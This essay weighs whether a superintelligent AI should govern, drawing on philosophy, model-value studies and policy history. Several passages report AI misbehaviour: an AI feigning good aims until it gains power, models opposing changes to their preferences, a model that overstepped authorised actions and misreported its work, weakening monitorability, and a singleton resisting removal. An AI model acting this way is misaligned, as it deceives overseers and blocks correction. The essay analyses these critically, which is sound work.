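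The system might have to shut down quite often, because people's extrapolated wishes may not converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders how a very large board in a mathematical game would end up, a question that would mean nothing to the hunter. The two might come to want similar things if they had the same education, but then much of their agreement would come from the choice of education. Shutting down safely also doesn't settle what to do about the valley, which will flood whether or not the residents' extrapolated wishes converge.

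Yudkowsky doesn't require unanimity. He suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish held by 60 per cent. For the two sides to balance, each person in the minority would have to count six times as much as each person in the majority. Someone has to decide how much influence strength of feeling should carry, which is the problem of Harsanyi's weights again.

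The designer also has to choose a method of extrapolation. Yudkowsky jokes that a designer could replace Fred with a potted plant and call the waving of its leaves Fred's volition. Serious methods could also give different results. One designer might try to make Fred wiser by giving him philosophy to read and another by sending him to church, and the two wiser Freds might want different things. Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people in the way they would wish. But the AI needs some initial method to find out what way that is. The choice of that method would be harmless if all initial methods led to the same answer, but there is no general reason to expect that.

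Yudkowsky was wary of people using his idea of extrapolating wishes on one another. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI might be reliable enough to go further. The residents of the valley would have to take its reliability on trust, because by definition they couldn't follow a long extrapolation of their own wishes.

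### What current models value

Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably pick the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, over that of a median human, but thought the choice would be close. Hubinger was still very worried about future models.

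That is one expert's impression of his own company's product. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, answering only "A" or "B", and swapped the order of each pair in case a model favoured whichever came first.

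From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Their method gives an outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and assumes that the model prefers x to y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If they differ by one unit and the variances add up to 1, it is 84 per cent.

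Larger models had more consistent preferences. In sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1 per cent of the time. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

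Consistent values can still be bad ones. To compare the value of different people's lives, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's utility for saving N people from a given country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

With this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The researchers used it to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life had the same utility as roughly ten American lives. The model's own wellbeing also had more utility than that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model's answers may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

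These ratios probably look more alarming than the choices behind them, because a slight preference can produce a large ratio. If two countries' curves have the same slope a and their constants differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). As an invented example, suppose the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, so that a is only 0.1, and d is 0.23. The exchange rate is then about ten to one, but if the variances add up to 1, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time. The models also had no way to answer that two lives were equally valuable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express are unstable across question formats.

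The more capable the models were, the more similar their values were. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models' training data overlaps. A moral realist might instead think that better reasoners are approaching the moral truth. Overlapping data seems the more likely explanation, because it also accounts for prejudices that the models share, such as valuing American and Japanese lives differently, which few realists would defend.

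Two other results bear on whether people could correct a system's aims. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, as Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals predicts, though the researchers stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist change. More encouragingly, they retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in scenarios the training had not covered.

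### When good behaviour doesn't carry over

Training can give a system good values for familiar situations and still leave it unprepared for new ones. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who calls this the "fundamental challenge" of alignment. Pachocki writes that as machines become smarter, they work with more abstract concepts and in environments less like those they trained in, and the values they learned may not carry over. A ruling system would face a severe form of this problem, because its developers could train it on history and simulations but could not give it practice at running a country that had handed over power.

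A newer model may not behave better than its predecessor, as OpenAI found in September 2026. The company had planned to launch a next-generation model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). It cancelled the release because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. These tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

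An official who did badly on either count would be unfit for delegated power. The case is hard to reconcile with the hope that better aims come automatically with greater ability, though one model doesn't establish a trend, and OpenAI found the problem in testing before the public had the model.

### How could people check a better judge?

Alexander's boldest design has people hand over power once they are satisfied that an AI is fully aligned, and Teslo asks how anyone could determine that. OpenAI is working towards a way to answer a similar question for a smaller decision, whether to continue training a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should ideally produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard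 to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

A track record is one form of evidence. If a system's chance of disaster is p for each decision, the probability that it makes n decisions without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians often treat 3/n as the highest plausible failure rate after such a record. After 300 decisions about flood defences without a disaster, the system might still fail about once in a hundred. For decisions about war or a new constitution, a country might have only ten to judge by, and ten decisions without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent.

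A long record could also mislead. By the rules of probability, evidence changes the odds that a system has good aims as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this record with good aims ÷ chance of this record with bad aims).

A system with bad aims would have a reason to behave well until it gained power, if it expected good behavior to help it gain that power. If it could do this reliably, a perfect record would be just as likely from a system with bad aims as from one with good aims, so the record wouldn't change the odds that its aims were good. A good record is therefore better evidence of a system's skill than of its aims.

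Governments could instead start with trials, letting the system manage floods in ten valleys while people manage ten others. This would work well for decisions that show results quickly, such as when to issue a warning. But if each valley has a 1 per cent chance of a severe flood each year, ten valleys can expect only one such flood in ten years. Some decisions, such as whether to go to war, can't be tried on a small scale. A trial would also show how many lives and how much money the system saved, but not whether saving them was worth moving people from their homes.

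People could also have rival systems criticise each other's plans, since a flaw is often easier to check than to find. If one system points out that another's plan depends on a culvert that clogs every autumn, an official can go and look. The method is weaker when the critics share the mistake. The most accurate models tend to make similar errors, and Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that their values become more similar too. If two systems disagree only about how much the farmer's attachment to his land should count, an official can't settle the disagreement by inspecting the site.

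Finally, people could ask the system to explain itself. Nobody has to take a machine-checked proof on trust, but most explanations of policy depend on the listener's judgement, and a very capable system might be good at influencing that. Such influence can serve the truth. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories (Fortune, 2025).

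A more intelligent system need not have better aims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So if a citizen finds a system's case for moving the valley convincing, that is evidence that the system is persuasive, but perhaps not strong evidence that the case is sound.

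Developers can look for more direct evidence by watching what a system does and reading the reasoning it writes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly use another language model as the monitor, which again raises the problem that both may make the same mistakes.

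In December 2026 the institute reported that this kind of checking is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that alignment is not solved and that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Many monitoring techniques are new, so better ones may reverse the trend. If they don't, people will have weaker evidence about the aims of more capable systems than they have about today's.

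## What does a society lose when one agent makes its decisions?

If people can't be sure of a system's aims before it takes power, they need a way to find and undo its mistakes afterwards. Societies now do much of this by dividing power. When one town floods behind its new levee and the next town stays dry, people in the first town can see what the second did and copy it. If a single agent decides for every town, people have no one else's decisions to compare with its own.

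### Experiments in living and in government

John Stuart Mill made this argument about individuals in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so it is useful to have "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions. Someone who lives in an unusual way tests that way of life for everyone else. Mill thought diversity would remain a good until mankind became much better at recognising all sides of the truth. He meant people in general, so handing decisions to a superintelligence would not by itself meet that condition.

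The philosopher Karl Popper applied a similar idea to government. According to Shalizi's *Karl Popper, 1902–1994*, he replaced the question of who should rule with the question of how to correct policy mistakes without violence. By that standard, Plato asked the wrong question when he looked for the wisest ruler. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that Popper thought Plato's ideal city would destroy the conditions for scientific and moral progress as well as freedom.

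Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means reforming one institution at a time, starting with the most urgent evils, and learning from the results. He preferred this to rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) sets out three of Popper's objections to blueprints. They need a ruler strong enough to override everyone who complains. They take generations to carry out, so a later ruler may undo an earlier one's work. Nobody has enough experience of such sweeping changes to predict their effects. An AI planner need not die or retire, so it could escape the second objection, and it might weaken the third, but it would still need the power to override everyone who complains.

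In a federal country, whole states can experiment with policy. The best-known statement of this idea is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), where he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* explains that Oklahoma had required a licence to sell ice and that Ernest Liebmann, who had none, challenged the law. The Court ruled for Liebmann and ended Oklahoma's experiment, which shows that states can experiment only if the central government lets them.

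The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements with many centres of decision-making, which she called polycentric. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world. These studies challenge the assumption that governments always look after such resources better than the people who use them.

### Fifty regions and one planner

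A simple model shows how much a society could gain from dividing power. Fifty regions face the same problem for 20 periods. Each has an independent 60 per cent chance of choosing the right policy at the start. After one period everyone can see which policies worked, and the regions that chose wrongly copy those that chose well. The chance that all fifty choose wrongly is 0.4⁵⁰, which is negligible, so every region has the right policy from the second period on. Over the 20 periods, a region can expect to have the right policy (0.6 + 19)/20, or 98 per cent, of the time.

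A single, much more skilled planner deciding for all fifty has a 95 per cent chance of being right. If it never revisits its choice, it averages 95 per cent. If it can see an error after one period and choose again with the same skill, its chance of still being wrong in period t is 0.05ᵗ, and it averages 99.7 per cent.

| Who decides | Average share right over 20 periods |
|---|---|
| Fifty regions, 60% skill, never copying | 60% |
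| Planner, 95% skill, never revisiting its choice | 95% |
| Planner, 60% skill, seeing its errors and choosing again | 96.7% |
| Fifty regions, 60% skill, copying what worked | 98% |
| Planner, 95% skill, seeing its errors and choosing again | 99.7% |

A planner that is no more skilled than the regions but checks its results does better than the far more skilled planner. In this case, detecting errors matters more than being skilled at avoiding them.

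The averages also don't show how the errors are distributed. With divided power, about 20 regions live with a bad policy for one period. If a single planner never revisits its decision, the whole country has a one in twenty chance of living with a bad policy for all 20 periods. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the phrase "All the eggs are in one basket" to make the same point about a world with one top decision-maker.

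The regions' advantage depends on fast and clear results. If it takes three periods to see which policies work, they average only 94 per cent, slightly less than the stubborn planner. The regions also need to make different choices at the start, because fifty governments that all followed the same AI model's advice would be more like one region with a 60 per cent chance.

However, the model overstates how well the planner that never revisits its choice would do, because it keeps the problem the same. Suppose there are only two policies, the right one changes after period 10, and it takes a period to notice. The regions start again and still average 91 per cent, while that planner averages 50 per cent.

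In the last row of the table, a skilled planner that corrects itself scores highest. This gives some support to the case for handover, but the score follows from what was assumed about the planner. Whether such a planner would do better than divided power in practice depends on how well real governments copy success and how well a real planner would notice failure.

### Do governments copy what works?

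The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives three reasons why a policy spreads: states compete, learn from each other, or simply imitate each other, often within the same party. Of these, only learning resembles what the fifty regions do.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was adoption by nearby states. States may have been learning from their neighbours, but they may also have been competing with them or facing similar problems. Since 2000, the best predictor has been adoption by states controlled by the same party. In the 2010s, unusually heavy adoption by nearby states was associated with about 50% higher odds that a state would adopt a policy. For a state where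 one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, unusually heavy adoption by other states under that party's full control was associated with nearly double the odds.

Voters' opinions explain little of this change. When DellaVigna and Kim controlled for migration between states and for similarity in voters' policy views across states, the influence of party control hardly changed. They also looked at states where one party had just gained full control. Since 1990, such states have become about two percentage points more likely to adopt a given policy that suits the new government, relative to policies that suit its opponents. There was no such effect before 1990.

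The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows the harm this can do. From 2014 the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90 per cent of it. Republican states tended to hold back, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics had not predicted how soon it joined.

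DellaVigna and Kim could judge whether a policy worked only for the few that economists had evaluated. Among those, party politics had come to matter more in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. This doesn't prove that states have stopped learning, and policies now spread faster than they used to. But in the model, regions that copy their allies regardless of results stay at 60 per cent on average. Real federations probably fall between 60 and 98 per cent, so a planner would have a lower figure to beat than the model suggests.

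### Mistakes that outlasted the evidence

Planners have also failed to learn, with much worse results. In the late 1920s the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko proposed chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring, which he said would greatly increase yields. Four leading specialists advised thorough testing in 1929, but the authorities ignored them and ordered immediate use in 1931 (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). By 1935 it was clear that the method took an unrealistic amount of work and could even do harm, because fewer seeds germinated.

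So the error became apparent within a few years. Lysenko blamed it on enemies, and Stalin liked that explanation. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the agricultural academy. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who had built a unique collection of the world's crop seeds, died of starvation in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko, with Stalin's approval, had genetics condemned as a false science. He was promising wheat yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare when 700 to 800 was normal.

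The correction came partly from places Stalin didn't control. Borinskaya and colleagues write that the discovery of the double helix abroad showed even non-biologists that Lysenko's ideas were absurd, and in 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter against his dominance. Changes of leader also helped. Criticism became easier after Stalin died in 1953, and genetics returned to education and research after the party removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. A world ruled by one permanent planner would have no foreign laboratories and no change of leader to correct its mistakes.

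China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside, was a failure to respond in time. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that after the state had taken its share of the grain, rural areas still had, on average, almost three times as much food as they needed to prevent mass deaths, but the food was in the wrong places. The government set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions.

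Suppose the planners expect 400 kilograms of grain per person in a fertile region and 300 in a poor one, and want to leave 250 in each. They set quotas of 150 and 50. If both harvests then fall by a quarter, to 300 and 225, and the quotas stay the same, the fertile region keeps 150 kilograms per person and the poor one 175. The region that grew more food has less to eat. These figures are invented, but Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the death rates. They estimate that the inflexible quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

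The government didn't respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after the worst months. It had also banned private grain stores and private trade and prevented peasants from moving, which made it hard for people to save themselves. Officials later let families grow sweet potatoes and sometimes ignored the black market, and this helped keep people alive until the next harvest.

Supporters of handover can fairly object that an AI system would have changed the quotas as soon as it received the harvest figures, and that it could communicate with the regions much better than the Chinese state did. This objection is weaker in Lysenko's case, because Stalin's government had been told about the problem and chose to punish the people who reported it. Greater intelligence would prevent that only if the ruler wanted to hear about its mistakes.

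### A planner that runs its own experiments

A planner could also try different policies in different regions, as China's government has done since 1980. A ministry picks trial sites, watches the results and then decides whether to extend the policy to the whole country. Many scholars credit this method with much of China's economic rise. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 633 of these trials and found three problems:

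- More than 80 per cent of the trials took place in areas that were better off than the rest. Nearly half of this bias came from officials' career interests and personal connections.
- During a trial, local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the area of policy concerned. They didn't do so when the policy went national.
- The central government didn't fully allow for either problem. If a trial site happened to receive a windfall from land sales, the policy was more likely to become national, though the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked.

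Once these policies were national, they did most good in places that resembled the trial sites.

A superintelligent planner could avoid most of these problems. Like any competent statistician, it could choose sites at random, track spending and discount windfalls. It could also coordinate trials better than fifty governments that never agreed on a common design, and it would probably learn faster than they do on questions such as which flood warning saves the most lives.

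But the planner would still choose what to try and what counts as success. If it compared levees with relocation by lives saved per pound, it might never test a scheme that let residents stay and accept the risk, and its results wouldn't show what it had missed. McKenzie Alexander describes how Soviet planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used. Factories scored better by making bigger sofas, and chandeliers so heavy that they could pull out of the ceiling. When power is divided, a region can use a different measure and show others the result, much as a rival firm can launch a product that everyone else has turned down.

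Bostrom replies that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies to protect against its own mistakes. That would preserve much of what Mill and Popper valued. But the variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it, and a region's experiment would be most at risk when its results showed that the singleton was wrong.

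### What divided power costs

The blogger Jack Despain Zhou rejects handover partly because he thinks conflict between wills is often productive. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) he argues that no arrangement can let everyone win, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", who would be right to resist. But conflict can also be pure waste, and the best case for a singleton rests on situations where it is.

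Imagine two towns on opposite banks of a river. Building a levee costs a town £2 million and spares it £3 million of flood damage, but pushes the water into the other town, where it does £3 million of damage. Each town gains £1 million by building, whatever the other does. If both build, the floods do as much damage as before and each town has wasted £2 million. Arms races have the same structure. Bostrom points out that they are costly even when they don't end in war, and that with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction.

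Divided power also encourages free-riding. If one of fifty regions spends £1 million on monitoring a new disease, and the monitoring brings £10 million of benefits spread evenly across the country, that region receives only £200,000 of them. Every region would gain if all of them paid, but each does better by leaving the monitoring to the others.

Small groups often keep themselves from overusing a shared resource. Ostrom reports that letting people talk to each other reduces overuse, even when game theory predicts that talk will make no difference. Farmers who share a canal can also see who is taking too much water. Her results are much less reassuring about rival states, which can build weapons in secret.

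Trial and error works badly against some shared threats, because people have to survive the errors to learn from them. Suppose any region could cause a disaster for everyone, for instance by letting a dangerous virus escape from a laboratory, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. With fifty regions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A single planner with a 5 per cent chance of the same mistake would be far safer, even though it is five times as likely as any one region to make it. Having many regions helped in the earlier model because one success was enough for all of them, but here it raises the chance of a failure that harms them all.

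Piecemeal reform can also stop short of the best outcome. McKenzie Alexander compares it to climbing in a mountain range, where a climber who only steps upwards may stop on a low peak. Moving a town might make sense only if the road, the school and the railway move too, and moving any one of them alone would make things worse. A single agent could move them all together. But McKenzie Alexander thinks existing governments can also treat connected problems as a group if they cooperate, without rebuilding a whole society.

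These harms are a stronger argument for a single decision-maker on particular problems, such as weapons and epidemics, than for one that decides everything. Fifty regions can each run their schools differently without endangering each other. Bostrom allows for a singleton of this limited kind, which would enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

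Even a limited singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It would need that power to stop an arms race for good, since otherwise a state could build weapons to escape it. The same power would let it defeat anyone who tried to remove it after a mistake. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and that it might then be permanently stable. People living under it would have to rely on it to notice its own errors and be willing to correct them.

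## Would deciding better give it the right to rule?

Suppose a superintelligent system correctly concludes that everyone should leave the valley. It has all the information it needs, aims at the residents' good and would detect any mistake it made. The farmer still refuses to go. If the premise of Authority is true, the system has the right to make him leave because it decides better than he or his government does.

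"Authority" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three:

- Permission to rule: the system does nothing wrong when it gives the farmer orders and enforces them.
- The power to create duties: the farmer ought to leave because the system has told him to, even if he had no duty to leave before.
- The right to rule: the system has both the permission and the power, and the farmer owes it his obedience.

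Permission to intervene is the easiest to justify. Anyone may drag a stranger off a collapsing bridge, but that doesn't give the rescuer the right to keep giving the stranger orders afterward.

An AI system might not need anyone's obedience. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a self-driving car can limit its speed without commanding its passenger to slow down. A system that ran a country's roads, banks and power supply could govern in much the same way, giving hardly any orders. It would still need a justification for controlling people who had never agreed to it.

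### Following a better judge

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority should help people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* sets out two of his conditions for justified authority. The normal justification thesis requires that a person act better on her own reasons if she lets the authority guide her than if she doesn't. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons be more important than deciding for oneself.

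Suppose the farmer has to decide on a hundred stormy nights whether to move his sheep uphill. He would get it right on 80 nights by himself, and the system would get it right on 95. If he obeys only when he agrees with the order, he does what he would have done anyway and is still right on 80. To do better, he has to follow some orders that look wrong to him. Raz therefore thinks a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons for and against an action, rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

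This is probably the best route from Capacity to Authority. The system helps the farmer do something he wants to do, which is keep his sheep from drowning, and it isn't treated as a superior being with a right to command. A superintelligence would also meet the first condition for nearly everyone on nearly every subject, which no human government does.

The independence condition is harder to meet. A system might choose a better husband for the teacher than she would, but most people think she should still make that choice. Deciding whether to leave the valley is partly like moving sheep and partly like choosing a husband. Supporters of handover need to show that politics is mostly like moving sheep. Even if they could show this for each decision separately, a person who handed over a thousand decisions, each for a good reason, might have few left to make.

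Choosing whom to obey is also difficult. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority makes up for the unreliability of the people who obey, so it is justified only if a policy of obeying doesn't bring back very similar problems. If two systems with good records disagree about the valley and the farmer picks the one that shares his prejudices, he is relying on his own poor judgement again. If there were only one system, he wouldn't have to choose, but somebody would have had to choose which one to install.

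In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority over you. A woman might save far more for her retirement if she did whatever her sister told her. She may be foolish to ignore the advice, but her sister can't demand obedience or punish her for buying a boat instead of saving. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* similarly argues that Raz's thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Darwall's objection seems right about the power to create duties, but it has less force against a supporter who claims only that the system would do nothing wrong by taking charge.

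### Results and competence

A supporter can also argue from results alone, setting aside the farmer's own reasons. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. If a superintelligent system became feasible and produced better consequences over time, democracy would no longer be legitimate by that standard.

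Many people would say that a foreign empire has no right to rule a small country, even if it would govern slightly better than the citizens do. Arneson could reply that this reaction may reflect history, since real empires mostly governed badly and in their own interest. He could also count the citizens' humiliation among the consequences of imperial rule. An AI system would then have to do enough good to outweigh whatever people lose by not governing themselves.

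Brennan, the critic of democracy, defends a right to competent government in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He describes three juries that convict a defendant. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts him for being a Muslim. Nobody should enforce such verdicts, and Brennan thinks nobody should enforce government decisions made in these ways either. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly alter their prospects, as a result of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision.

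Brennan applies this to voters too, because a vote is power over other people. In a country with n voters, each holds one nth of the power over everyone else, and he asks why any particular stranger should have even that much. This is a problem for people who oppose handing power to a superintelligent system in the name of self-government, because a citizen who is outvoted already has to live by her neighbours' decision rather than her own.

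Supporters of handover can't simply use the argument, though. It relies on Brennan's "anti-authority tenet", which gives a reason to keep incompetent people out of power but no reason to put the most competent in. A defendant has a right to a competent jury but not to the best one in the world. Supporters could answer that the standard of competence rises with the means available. A surgeon who would have been competent in 1900 would be negligent now, and a minister who ignored a far better adviser might be too. But the minister could meet the higher standard by consulting the system without giving it her job.

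The competence principle would also bind a ruling AI. Brennan applies it to each decision separately, so a jury that handles nearly all its cases well can't excuse a careless verdict by citing the others, and an AI couldn't justify a careless decision by its average record. The method matters even when the answer is right. In one of Brennan's examples, a doctor chooses a drug because a witchdoctor read its name in a pattern of alphabet soup, and this wrongs the patient even if the drug happens to be the right one.

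### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. He denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule, and calls the inference that it does the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to an expert who claims power that "You might be correct", but "what makes you boss?" He notes that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

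Estlund's main reason is that people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. If knowledge gave a right to rule, and one religion were true, its followers could rule everyone who mistakenly doubted it. He requires a justification that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He doesn't specify exactly which points of view qualify, but he excludes crazy and vicious ones, so a racist's objection to equality has no weight. Some mistaken points of view do qualify. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, Estlund writes, atheists might still be entitled to object to laws based on Catholic doctrine.

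A superintelligence that had discovered the moral truth would be in the same position as that pope. If reasonable people doubted its aims, it would have no right to rule them, even if their doubts were mistaken.

Supporters could reply that strong enough evidence would rule out reasonable doubt. Brennan argues that no reasonable person could object to an exam for voters if people had indisputable evidence that it separated the competent from the incompetent. Nobody has evidence like that about an AI system's aims, but if somebody did, Estlund's objection would be much weaker.

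Even proof that a superintelligent system decides better wouldn't always justify forcing people to obey it. Brennan illustrates the expert/boss fallacy with a nutritionist who knows which diet would be good for you and someone with indisputable proof that you would love the new Celine Dion album, neither of whom may force you. These are private choices, however, and one person's refusal to leave a valley could stop a levee from being built or put rescuers at risk.

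Another possible reply is that democracies fail Estlund's test too. Steingrüber and Baum note that every democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject. Estlund defends democracy by comparing it to trial by jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the truth. If only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well. He thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view can accept, even if a more accurate procedure exists.

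Suppose a coin toss would get half of a country's yes-or-no decisions right, a democracy 60 per cent and the system 95 per cent. Under Estlund's account, if reasonable people reject the system, the democracy has authority even though it makes 35 more wrong decisions in every hundred. That may be acceptable when the decisions are about the height of a levee. When they are about famines, the extra errors are much harder to defend, and it is harder to believe that everyone who rejects the system is being reasonable.

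Supporters might also try to rule without claiming to know the moral truth. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose the system gives a 60 per cent chance to a view on which moving the residents is better than letting them stay by 2 points, and a 40 per cent chance to a view on which it is worse by 10. The expected value of moving them is

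0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8,

so the system would let them stay, although it thinks the first view is more likely to be right. This is more modest than imposing one morality on everybody. But as Steingrüber and Baum observe, the result is only as well justified as the rule itself, and reasonable people could reject the rule, the probabilities or the common scale.

### Decisions that people can't follow

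The philosopher John Danaher raised a related worry in a 2016 article about "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He argued that algorithms could produce better decisions by methods that people can't understand or take part in, and that this would make public decisions less legitimate. People could resist by limiting the use of algorithms, or try to keep up with them, for instance by making them more transparent. Danaher thought neither response was likely to work without risking other things people value in how societies make decisions.

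The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell that whoever has power over them is using it legitimately and with proper authority, and that the powerful therefore owe the community explanations. A superintelligence might explain its decisions better than any minister, so it could perhaps meet part of this demand. But Lazar also cares about who has the authority to decide, and explaining a decision well doesn't confer that authority.

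An AI ruler might claim authority on the ground that it carries out the people's will more faithfully than any parliament. Revel and Pénigaud recall Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), in which the computer Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. They think it is more dangerous for a government to appear to match the people's will perfectly than to fall short. If a government could claim to represent the people perfectly, it could silence its opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. A gap between the people and their representatives leaves room for someone to say the government has got it wrong.

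### Equality, freedom and taking part

Other critics object to the relationship between ruler and ruled, however good the decisions are. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people tend to be biased towards their own interests when they judge what is fair, so if a few people decide for everyone, the rest can't see that they are being treated as equals. Giving everyone an equal vote lets them see it. A superintelligence with good aims might weigh each person's interests correctly, but people could check that they had an equal vote much more easily than they could check how it weighed their interests.

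In *Rule Over None II* (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny also defends democracy by appeal to social equality. He worries about hierarchies that place some people above others. He argues that when everyone has an equal say, people still have to obey decisions they dislike, but they aren't the inferiors of any particular person or class.

This objection may not apply to a machine. If everyone were equally subject to a system that nobody controlled, no person would rank above any other. Supporters could even say that this would be more equal than a parliament, whose members have more power than ordinary citizens. But this reply depends on where the system's aims come from. Steingrüber and Baum argue that when an AI system's built-in rules coerce people, the main coercer is the person or organisation that chose the rules. If a company's employees had chosen the ruling system's aims, everyone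 else would live under those employees' decisions, perhaps for ever.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires not having a master. A slave with a kind owner may be able to do everything he wants, but only because the owner allows it. People under a benevolent superintelligence would be in a similar position unless they could control it. This is a more direct objection to handover than Kolodny's, since it doesn't obviously depend on the master being human.

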